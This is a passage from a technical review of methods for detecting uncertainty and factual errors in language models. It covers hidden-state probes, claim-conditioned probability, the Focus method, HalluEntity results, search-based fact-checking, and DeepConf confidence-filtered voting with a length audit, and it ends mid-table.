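A probe on hidden states may only detect uncertainty that the token probabilities already show. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026), an independent researcher, tried to measure what remains of the probe's signal after removing this overlap, using small and mid-sized open models.

He records the model's log loss on each token in passages from Wikipedia. He fits a simple formula that predicts this loss from the highest probability in the distribution and the size of the hidden state. He trains the probe to recognise tokens whose loss is higher than the formula predicts. For example, if the top probability is 0.9 and the formula predicts a loss of 0.5, a token with a loss of 3 gets the label 1 and a token with a loss of 0.1 gets the label 0.

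An "error" in this training is a next word to which the model gave a low probability, so a true sentence with an unusual word would count.

For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the top probability and the size of the hidden state. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation. Most of what an ordinary probe detects is therefore already available from the output.

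The output also contains some of the remaining signal. When he also controlled for entropy, the correlation fell to 0.211 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In a separate test, he controlled for the predictions of a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer, and about half of the remaining correlation was still present in both models. This suggests that the middle layers contain some information that the output loses, but less than the first comparison implies.

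The strength of this signal varied widely:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation after controlling for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |

Pythia is a family of research models trained in nearly the same way, so comparing them is the best test of architecture. The three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) all scored about 0.10, while the other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two matters.

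The paper's title overstates the role of architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, yet one has a strong signal and the other almost none. Their training must account for at least part of the difference. The signal also changed during training. In Pythia 1.4B, it started at 0.297, dropped to 0.113, recovered to 0.214 and ended at 0.106, while the model steadily improved at predicting text. Measuring at a different point in training could have put the same model in the other group.

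Carmichael then applied the probe, without further training, to questions about supplied passages, medical exam questions and TruthfulQA. The probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of the answers, and he counted the errors that only the probe flagged. In seven of nine tests, these errors made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

Flagging answers at random could work about as well as the probe. If the confidence monitor catches 35% of errors, a second monitor that flags 20% of answers at random will catch another $0.20 \times 0.65 = 13\%$ of all errors. Carmichael calculated the same random baseline for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where the probe reached 14.9%. He did not calculate a baseline for the question-answering tests, so they do not show that the probe adds anything useful there. He also acknowledges that, at every flag rate, the answers the confidence monitor flagged were wrong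 more often than those the probe flagged.

The probe was near chance on the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, which are the closest match to Model C, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 for three instruction-tuned models. The probes in *HACK* did better on a different problem, in which they learned from labelled right and wrong answers and the model had the correct answer available.

### Raw logits and fragile predictions

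Other researchers look for information that softmax removes, such as the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two tokens with logits of 10 and 7 have the same probabilities, 95% and 5%, as two with logits of 3 and 0. *Semantic Energy* (2025) keeps the overall level by replacing the probabilities in semantic entropy with a quantity calculated from the logits. Spilled energy, a method from February 2026, uses logits from consecutive steps.

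Log loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the overall level of the logits. *Semantic Energy* acknowledges that logits carry extra information only through side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the network. Comparing raw logits between steps also requires caution, because their overall level could change for reasons unrelated to the truth of the answer.

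A high probability can also be fragile, in the sense that a small change inside the network would alter it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, cite earlier work in which changing the order of the examples in a prompt moved accuracy between 54% and 93%. They propose the Token Constraint Bound, which estimates how far the final hidden state can move before the next-token distribution changes by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$:

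$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector of weights that the final layer uses to compute its logit, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by probability. With only two possible tokens whose vectors are a distance $D$ apart, the formula becomes

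$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)\,D}$$

If the leading token has a probability of 0.97, the bound is about $24\epsilon$ when the distance $D$ is 1 and $6\epsilon$ when $D$ is 4. The prediction with $D = 4$ is only about as stable as one with a probability of 0.87 and $D = 1$. Two answers with the same probability can therefore differ in how easily a change in the hidden state would disturb them.

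The formula for the bound limits the change in the whole distribution, and only approximately, although Liu and colleagues describe the bound as the change needed to overturn the top token. These two quantities can differ greatly. If 10,000 tokens are equally probable and each vector is at a distance of 1 from the average, the bound is $100\epsilon$. By this measure, a model with that flat distribution is four times as stable as the one with 97% on a single token. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with how flat the distribution was. Among 360 high-confidence predictions, that correlation was only 0.08, and the bound instead rose with the gap between the top two logits (0.62). The bound is therefore informative about fragility only after another measure has established that the model is confident.

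A more direct measure of what would overturn the top token is the smallest change in the hidden state that brings a rival level with it. For top token $k$ and rival $j$, with logits $u_k$ and $u_j$, this is

$$\frac{u_k-u_j}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert}$$

In the example with a probability of 0.97, the gap between the logits is 3.5, so the required change is 3.5 when $D$ is 1 and 0.9 when $D$ is 4. Neither this measure nor the Token Constraint Bound tests whether an answer is true. They might help find answers that depend on the wording of a prompt, but a falsehood the model has learned well can also be stable.

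A 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, claims that the runner-up tokens reveal confident fabrications, because they cluster around the truth when a model has learned the answer and scatter when the answer is invented. In the author's own unreviewed tests, the AUC was 0.95 on one model, but only about 0.60 for a single invented fact in an otherwise correct answer. The claim still needs independent testing.

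## Long texts: finding the false name in a fluent paragraph

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a biography or a report can mix true and false statements in one sentence. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola, Florida", which gets the nationality right but the date wrong. The sentence comes from a test set of 157 biographies that *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) divided into words and short phrases. A biography contains about 120 of these units on average, and 15% of them are false. A reader can't tell from one score for the whole text which 18 units to doubt, and a system that rejects the text also loses the 102 that are right.

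Scoring each token separately shows where to look, but, as with short answers, a low probability may reflect only a choice of wording. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an answer about a price. If the model's probability is divided between "699" and "499" after "and $1,", the price is uncertain, whereas a division between "an" and "the" after "$1,699 with" affects only the wording. The entropy can be the same in both places.

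### Claim-conditioned probability

A model can be undecided about which fact to mention next, how to word it, or what the fact is. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that only doubt about the fact itself suggests an error. Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), removes the rest in three steps:

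1. The software takes the ten most probable candidates for a word, including the one the model wrote.
2. It puts each candidate in place of the written word. A small model trained to compare statements then decides whether the new version implies the original, contradicts it or does neither.
3. It divides the probability of the candidates that keep the meaning by the probability of those that either keep or contradict it:

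$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradicting})}$$

Candidates that do neither would begin a different claim, so they drop out of the calculation.

Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.40 to each of three words in Flaherty's biography, which later mentions his "numerous films":

| Word written | Other candidates | Effect on the claim | Calculation | CCP |
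|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | "who" 0.35, "known" 0.25 | Different claim | 0.40 / 0.40 | 1.00 |
| numerous | "many" 0.60 | Same meaning | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1949 | "1947" 0.35, "1951" 0.25 | Contradiction | 0.40 / 1.00 | 0.40 |

CCP distinguishes the year from the other two words, while ordinary probability does not. A claim's score is one minus the product of its words' CCP values. If all the other words have a CCP of 1, the birth date claim scores 0.60 and the films claim scores 0. Function words such as "in" automatically count as 1.

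Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people, with labels from the automatic fact-checker FActScore. CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across four models writing in English, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for ordinary probability. All the scores became less accurate when the test included later sentences. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones.

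### Passing doubt from one word to the next

CCP assesses each word separately, so it can miss an error that follows from an earlier one. If a model has invented a birth date, the birthplace it writes next may have a high probability and still be false. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, address this with a method known as Focus. An earlier version of the *HalluEntity* paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), gives the calculation:

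1. The software picks out keywords, such as names and numbers, and gives every other token a score of zero.
2. It adjusts the next-token distribution to give rare tokens more weight. It then combines the negative log-probability of the written token with the entropy to get the token's own score, $h_i$.
3. It adds a share of the doubt about earlier tokens:

$$s_i = h_i + 0.9\sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,s_j$$

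The weights $a_{ij}$ come from the model's attention heads and show how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$. Suppose "Pensacola" has a score of 1.2 on its own, with 70% of its attention on "1949", which scores 4.0, and 30% on "actor", which scores 2.0. The method adds $0.9 \times (0.7 \times 4.0 + 0.3 \times 2.0) = 3.06$, which raises the score for "Pensacola" to 4.26, the highest of the three. This helps if the model invented the date and the place together, but causes a false alarm if the place is right.

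Focus is also hard to use in practice because modern software speeds up attention with methods that do not make the attention weights it needs available (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025, *MUCH*).

### Five scores on 18,785 entities

Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity from biographies that already came with lists of short facts, each marked true or false. GPT-4o, guided by two hand-labelled examples, matched the facts to the original wording, and the researchers checked and corrected its work. This produced 18,785 labelled units averaging 1.63 words. Yeh and colleagues call them all entities, but they include phrases such as "strategic thinking" and neutral words such as "he" and "on", which always count as true.

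They compared five scores, each calculated with 17 open models: likelihood (the negative log-probability of the written token), entropy, CCP, Focus and SAR, which gives a token more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence. The earlier version of the paper reports these results for Llama 3 8B, using the threshold that gives each score its best F1. The last column applies the results to a typical biography with 120 units, 18 of which are false.

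| Score | AUROC | Share of flagged units that were false | Share of false units flagged | Units flagged out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% | about 74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% | about 91 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% | 120 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% | about 35 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% | about 31 |

Focus also did best across all the model families. Larger models rarely helped, and most gains from size were below 0.01. When less than 10% of a biography was false, every score did poorly, with an F1 of around 0.2.

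Likelihood and entropy flagged too many units partly because names and other informative words often have a low probability even when they are right. Models are also less certain at the start of a sentence, which causes false alarms, and more certain later on, which hides errors. But errors were more common late in a sentence: 36% of the last six words were false, compared with 9% of the first six.

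The choice of threshold exaggerates the problem. Flagging every unit gives an F1 of 0.26, and entropy's best was 0.28. When a score is this weak, the threshold that maximises F1 tends to flag almost everything. A stricter threshold would raise fewer alarms but miss more errors.

Some of Focus's advantage probably comes from using parts of speech. Nouns, names, numbers and adjectives make up 47% of the words in HalluEntity, and 29% to 36% of each type are false. A rule that flagged all of them without using probabilities would be right about 32% of the time, not far below Focus's 38%. The comparison is approximate because these rates count words, while the table counts units.

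In addition, the 17 models assigned probabilities to biographies that GPT-3.5 had written, so a low probability may mean only that Llama would have worded the text differently. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this kind of test because the text does not match what the scoring model would have written. But in their own test, each model assigned probabilities to text it had written itself, and ordinary probability still did little better than the 0.57 in the table.

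*MUCH* also uses the writing model's own probabilities. It contains 4,873 short answers in English, French, German and Spanish, which a simple program divided into claims at punctuation and common words. The probability of the top token at each step had an AUROC of 0.732, and CCP reached 0.772. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers kept only answers for which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every label. That removed about a quarter of the original answers, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

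In that test, CCP increased generation time by 124%, while the simple probability increased it by 0.5%. Fadeeva and colleagues measured 3% to 8% for CCP, excluding the step that splits the text into claims, so its overhead depends heavily on the set-up.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* replaces CCP's comparison model with a table of which tokens appear next to each other on Wikipedia. "699" and "499" tend to have the same neighbours, so the method treats them as rival answers. It added 5.6% to generation time on an ordinary processor, compared with 46% for CCP on a graphics processor. CCP had a slightly higher AUROC overall, but at strict thresholds, which caught no more than 20% of the false claims, an average of 78% of the new method's alarms were right, compared with 69% of CCP's. Dentan and colleagues chose the new method's settings on the same 698 answers, but its trade-off between speed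 and accuracy held on 4,673 others without further tuning.

### Probes trained with web search

To train their probes on hidden states, Obeso and colleagues had five open models write long answers to prompts about specialist topics, famous people, court cases and academic references. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and citations, searched the web for each one, and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. The training set had about 25,000 answers, including short ones to trivia questions.

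In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so labelling every token as false would train the probe to flag correct tokens. The training therefore also uses the highest score within each phrase, which must be high if the phrase is false and low if it is true. This requires only one token in a false phrase to score high, but every token in a true phrase to score low.

Besides these linear probes, Obeso and colleagues trained a version that adds small trainable parts, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers. The adapters can change what the model writes. When training penalized changes to the output, an adapted version of Llama 3.1 8B kept almost the same distributions and still had an AUROC of 0.89.

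The next table shows the AUROC for distinguishing false names, dates and citations from true ones. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Method | LongFact, Llama 3.1 8B | LongFact, Llama 3.3 70B | HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
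| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probability scores did much worse on long texts than on short trivia answers, while the probes' performance dropped less. But on long texts, probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts.

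Suppose a report contains 100 names, dates and citations, and 20 are false. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, or 8 items, the LoRA probe on the 70B model would catch 14 of the false ones, while entropy would catch 6. The probe would still miss 6 errors, and Obeso and colleagues do not consider it reliable enough for practical use.

The test also favours the probes, because the same search-based labelling produced both their training data and the labels used to score them. If Claude found nothing about an obscure but real person, that name counted as hallucinated, and a probe could learn to flag obscure names. Entropy and perplexity aren't trained on the labels, so they couldn't benefit in this way. Obeso and colleagues checked the labelling by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.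 A person agreed with it on 84% of a separate sample of 50 items.

The probes also worked on text from other models, where their AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on their own model's text. They therefore seem to detect general signs of a doubtful statement more than uncertainty specific to one model. A probe used this way checks finished text, because a second model has to read what the first one wrote.

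### Comparing the text with other samples or with sources

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, needs only text. The model writes several more responses to the same prompt, and the software measures how inconsistent each one is with the statement being checked, as *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (2024) describes. If five more biographies of Flaherty gave five different birth dates, the original date would look doubtful. Like semantic entropy, the method would miss a wrong date that all five repeated.

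Long texts make this comparison harder, because another biography may leave out the birth date. Generating five extra biographies also takes about five times as much computation as generating the original. On long texts, Obeso and colleagues' adaptation of semantic entropy did no better than token probabilities.

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks a text against Wikipedia. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. The software retrieves passages for each statement, and a language model labels the statement as supported or unsupported by them. SAFE, a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, also splits a text into separate claims and checks each one against outside evidence.

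Fadeeva and colleagues tested FActScore on 100 claims from biographies by Vicuna 13B, an older open model. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 77.2% of the claims, and its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for CCP, which used no outside source. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can be a strong alternative to fact-checking with outside knowledge, but the evidence is thin. If about 20 of the 100 claims were false, the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.06, as large as the gap between them. FActScore also gives only a yes or no, which tends to give a lower AUROC than a graded score.

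The labelling by Obeso and colleagues is a more recent search-based check. In the report with 20 false items out of 100, its measured error rates would give 16 true alarms and about 13 false ones. These figures are not directly comparable with the LoRA probe's 14 true and 8 false alarms, because the probe was scored on its agreement with this labelling, including the labelling's mistakes, while the labelling itself was tested on errors whose location was known.

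*Enoki* (2026) compares newer text-based detectors on HalluEntity. Smaller models trained to spot unsupported passages had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.72, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted without special training, reached 0.78. The paper's own method extracts individual facts, links them to the words in the text and verifies them. Its best version, which extracts the facts with a large open model, reached 0.80, and a version that uses fixed rules instead reached 0.76.

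These values are close to the 0.78 for Focus, but ranking easy words such as "he" and "on" below false names raises AUROC. It has less effect on the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the share of correct alarms over all thresholds. Random flagging would score about 0.15 on this measure on HalluEntity. Focus scored 0.40, GPT-5.2 0.37 and the best version of Enoki 0.55, so Enoki's alarms were more often right. The comparison with Focus is less certain because its result comes from a different study.

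### One wrong birth date, two kinds of check

A monitor that runs during generation can score "1949" in Flaherty's biography as soon as the model writes it. If the model spread its probability over several years, CCP is low at that token, and the system can mark the year before the model writes the birthplace. But CCP would be just as low if 1949 were a correct guess, and a low score does not supply the right date. If the model learned the wrong date from its training text and gave it a probability of 0.97, CCP would be at least 0.97 and the monitor would probably not flag it.

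A probe might do better if it has learned to recognise doubtful biographical details. However, December 18, 1949 is a real date attached to the wrong person, and Obeso and colleagues warn that their method is less suited to false links between real things than to invented names.

A search-based check would split the finished sentence into four statements, covering Flaherty's nationality, profession, date of birth and place of birth. At three searches per statement, it would need 12 searches, plus at least one call to a language model for each statement. If a reliable biography gives a different date of birth, the check has shown that the claim is false and found the correction, whether the model gave the claim a probability of 0.40 or 0.97.

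Any of these steps can fail. Fadeeva and colleagues could not match about 5% of the claims extracted from Vicuna 13B's output to the original text, so a checker may judge a claim correctly and still be unable to locate it in the paragraph. The search may return a page about another person with the same name, or the website where the model learned the wrong date. For a little-known actor, it may return nothing useful, so the date is neither confirmed nor refuted.

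## Reasoning chains: stopping a solution when confidence falls

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a hard mathematics problem. The model may correct a false step later, so an error matters only if it changes the final answer. A monitor therefore has to assess the solution as a whole rather than each step, and it saves computation only if it detects a bad solution before the model finishes writing it.

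Majority voting, or self-consistency, is the standard way to get a more reliable answer. The model solves the same problem many times with random sampling, and the software returns the most common final answer. If 40% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a single solution is probably wrong, but a vote over several hundred will almost always be right. But if 45% of the solutions share one wrong answer, adding more solutions makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

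Voting takes a lot of computation. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, rose from 68% with one solution per problem to 82% with a vote over 512 (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The 511 extra solutions per problem took 100 million more tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence*, the August 2025 paper from Meta and the University of California San Diego that reports these figures, introduces DeepConf, a method that uses token probabilities to leave weak solutions out of the vote or to stop the model from finishing them.

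### How DeepConf scores and stops a solution

DeepConf first gives every position in a solution a token confidence:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most probable token at position $i$, and $k$ is the number of top tokens included. A negative mean log-probability usually measures uncertainty, as it does in perplexity. Here a high value means confidence, because the average runs over the candidates for one position, whichever of them the model writes. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, and their negative logarithms are large.

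With $k = 3$, Model A from the Australian example has probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The three terms are 0.03, 3.91 and 4.61, so its confidence is 2.85. Model B, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, has terms of 0.92, 1.05 and 1.39 and a confidence of 1.12, close to the minimum of 1.10 for an even split. Model C, which gives Sydney a high probability, has the same confidence as Model A.

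The leading token contributes almost nothing to Model A's score, so the measure depends mainly on how improbable the less likely tokens are. If Model A's remaining 3% were split into 2.9% and 0.1%, its confidence would rise from 2.85 to 3.49, although the probability of Canberra would stay the same and the entropy would hardly change.

Confidence varies too much from token to token to judge a solution by single tokens, so DeepConf averages it over a sliding window, usually the latest 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues reduce these averages to one score per solution in several ways, including taking the lowest window average or the mean of the lowest tenth. Another score, tail confidence, is the average over only the last 2,048 tokens of the solution.

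DeepConf has two modes. In the first, the model completes all its solutions, and the software then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% for a vote weighted by confidence. Keeping 10% of 512 solutions leaves about 51.

The second mode stops solutions early, using the lowest window average:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up solutions to the problem, and the software records the lowest window average of each.
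2. The software sets a threshold from these 16 values. The strict version uses the 90th percentile, which about 14 of the warm-up solutions would themselves fail to reach. The lenient version uses the 10th percentile.
3. The model writes further solutions, and the software stops each one as soon as its current window average falls below the threshold. A stopped solution gets no vote.
4. Sampling ends when one answer holds at least 95% of the vote weight, or when the number of solutions reaches the budget, for example 512.

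DeepConf sets a separate threshold for each problem, so it compares a model's solutions only with one another. If all 16 warm-up solutions are wrong, it still selects the ones with the highest confidence and returns an answer.

### Complete solutions and early stopping

The method requires the token probabilities of the reasoning itself, which commercial services often hide. Fu and colleagues tested it with five open models on four competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem, they generated a pool of 4,096 solutions and averaged the results over 64 runs, each using samples from that pool. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, a harder student tournament that also has 30 problems. The results for complete solutions use tail confidence with the most confident tenth kept, and those for early stopping use the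 strict threshold.

| Model | Competition | One solution | Plain vote of 512 | Complete solutions, top tenth | Early stopping | Tokens saved by early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 77.6 | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 43.8% |
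| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 76.2% |

The two best-known figures, 99.9% accuracy and 84.7% fewer tokens, come from different modes. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 99.9% on AIME only when it wrote all 512 solutions in full, which saved no tokens. With early stopping, it used 84.7% fewer tokens and reached 97.9%. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is also less than one problem out of 30, and the 64 runs reused the same problems and the same pool of solutions.

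On HMMT, keeping only the most confident tenth of solutions lowered the same model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9% when they were ranked by tail confidence, to 90.5% when ranked by the lowest tenth of windows, and to 80.3% when ranked by average confidence over the whole solution. Filtering can overturn a correct vote when wrong solutions are the most confident. For example, if 300 of 512 solutions are right, the plain vote is right, but the filtered vote is wrong if 30 of the 51 most confident solutions share a wrong answer.

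Keeping only the top tenth of solutions, ranked by their lowest window average, raised accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations of model and competition, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping the top 90% was safer, but the average gain was only 0.2 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which a model is confidently wrong. Reinforcement learning narrows the next-token distribution, which may make such problems more common in reasoning models.

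The gains came from removing solutions rather than weighting votes. Over 23 combinations, which include some science questions, weighting each vote by the solution's average confidence left mean accuracy at 83.0%, the same as plain voting. Keeping only the tenth of solutions with the highest tail confidence raised it to 84.5%. Filtering instead by confidence in the first tenth of each solution lowered accuracy to 81.9%. Fu and colleagues suggest that models use those early tokens to restate the problem and plan.

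Much of the saving in tokens comes from ending the vote once the solutions agree, which does not require confidence scores. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the strict threshold cut tokens by 30% on its own and by 67% with the agreement rule. The lenient threshold cut them by only 3% on its own and by 56% with the rule. Plain voting with the same agreement rule would probably have achieved most of that 56%.

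### How much of the score is length

A reasoning model's longer solutions tend to be wrong more often than its shorter ones, so a score that only measured length would appear to detect errors. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether DeepConf's confidence score merely reflects length. The test used 8,000 solutions from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, 16 for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school problems from GSM8K.

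The AUROC in this audit compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so separating easy problems from hard ones does not raise a score's AUROC. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicted the score from the logarithm of the solution's length, then ranked solutions by how far their actual scores were above or below the line.

| Ranking of solutions | MATH500 | GSM8K |
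|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window average with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone beat the confidence score on MATH500 and matched it on GSM8K. With length controlled for, the score was no better than chance on either benchmark.

Longer solutions are more likely to get a low score because the score is the minimum across all windows. If each window has a 10% chance of falling below some level, a solution with one window has a 10% chance of a low score, while a solution with five independent windows has a $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ chance, even if its reasoning is just as good.

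Mallappa found that confidence drifts slowly, staying above or below its usual level for long stretches. Values that are high or low together do not cancel out within a 2,048-token window, and a longer solution gives the average more time to drift low. If token confidences varied independently, averaging would nearly remove this effect. The standard deviation of the average would be about 45 times smaller than that of a single token, so the lowest window would differ little from the others.

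Mallappa checked this within individual solutions, so differences between good and bad solutions could not affect the result. As the examined portion of a MATH500 solution grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window average fell by 0.74. Randomly shuffling the same tokens, which destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same pattern of drift but otherwise random timing, the fall was 1.10. The drift alone can therefore produce the whole decline, even if the reasoning does not get worse.

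Early stopping showed no advantage in this audit either. On MATH500, the best confidence rule reached 88.4% accuracy at half the full token count, while sampling fewer solutions reached 90.0%. On GSM8K, all the rules were within 0.6 points of one another at 40% to 70% of the full token count. A fixed length limit did much worse on both sets because it cut off long solutions that would have voted for the right answer.

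The token confidences did contain a weak signal apart from length. In wrong solutions, confidence varied slightly more from one token to the next. A score based on this variation kept an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets after controlling for length, but adding it to length did not improve the ranking.

Words such as "Wait" partly explain low confidence. Confidence dropped sharply at these words and recovered over about 50 tokens. Wrong solutions also contained more of them (6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH500, compared with 5.8 in right solutions). *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where the average probability of "Wait" at the start of a paragraph was 25.8% in wrong solutions and 15.4% in right ones. Fu and colleagues regard such words as disruptions that lead to later errors, but Hwang and colleagues suggest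 that models use them to revise faulty reasoning. If Hwang and colleagues are right, a stopping rule may cut off a solution while the model is correcting it.

### What the audit leaves open

Mallappa acknowledges that the audit's results may not hold for the models and problems that DeepConf was built for. The audit's model was small, and among its solutions that reached an answer, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than 2,048 tokens. Each of these has only one window, so its lowest window average is the average over the whole solution.

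The comparison needs both right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both. The 95% interval for the MATH500 score with the effect of length removed is 0.372 to 0.607, so the data do not rule out a modest useful signal.

MATH500 also left almost no room for better selection. The plain vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 solutions was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect filter could have gained only one problem out of 200. GSM8K is a better test, since the plain vote was right on 91.0% of problems and at least one solution was right on 98.0%. The early-stopping test set its thresholds from four warm-up solutions instead of 16.

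The explanation based on the minimum applies directly to DeepConf's early stopping but not to its 99.9% result, which used tail confidence. The tail covers at most 2,048 tokens, so a longer solution does not get more chances to score low. Tail confidence could still be related to length in other ways, and in the audit it ranked solutions no better than length did. Fu and colleagues compared their confidence measures with one another but not with length. Ranking their existing pools of solutions by length would show how much of the gain on larger models length explains.

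Another group, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), used DeepConf as a baseline in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*. Their setting was far from the original, with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and at most eight solutions per problem. With eight solutions on GSM8K, DeepConf reached 33.4%, while plain voting reached 31.6% at temperature 1 and 41.3% at temperature 0.6. For this model, lowering the temperature improved plain voting by 9.7 points, whereas DeepConf beat voting at temperature 1 by only 1.8 points. Eight solutions are too few for DeepConf's 16-solution warm-up, so this result provides little evidence about early stopping.

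### Whether uncertainty falls at every step

DeepConf measures uncertainty about the next token. A monitor could instead track uncertainty about the final answer as the reasoning proceeds. Zhao (2026) did this in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*. Zhao split a solution into steps, had the model finish the solution five times after each step, and calculated the entropy of the five final answers. This is a form of answer sampling, like discrete semantic entropy, and does not use the next-token distribution directly.

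Suppose the five answers after the first step split 3–1–1, which gives an entropy of 0.95 nats. In one solution, the answers then split 4–1 and finally agree, so entropy falls to 0.50 and then to zero. In another, they split 2–1–1–1 before agreeing, so entropy rises to 1.33 before falling to zero. Entropy falls by the same total in both solutions, but steadily only in the first. Zhao's definition of a steady fall also allows entropy to stay level or rise by up to 0.01 nats.

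On 300 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 221 solutions met this definition, and 68.8% of them were right, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The size of the total fall was almost uncorrelated with correctness (rank correlation −0.06). The total fall can be large when the model quickly settles on a wrong answer, and it is zero when the model gives the same answer from the start, whether or not that answer is right. For the same reason, a steady fall does not rule out confident errors.

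The direction of the result held in other tests, but its size varied:

| Test | Steady solutions right | Other solutions right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 68.8% | 46.8% |
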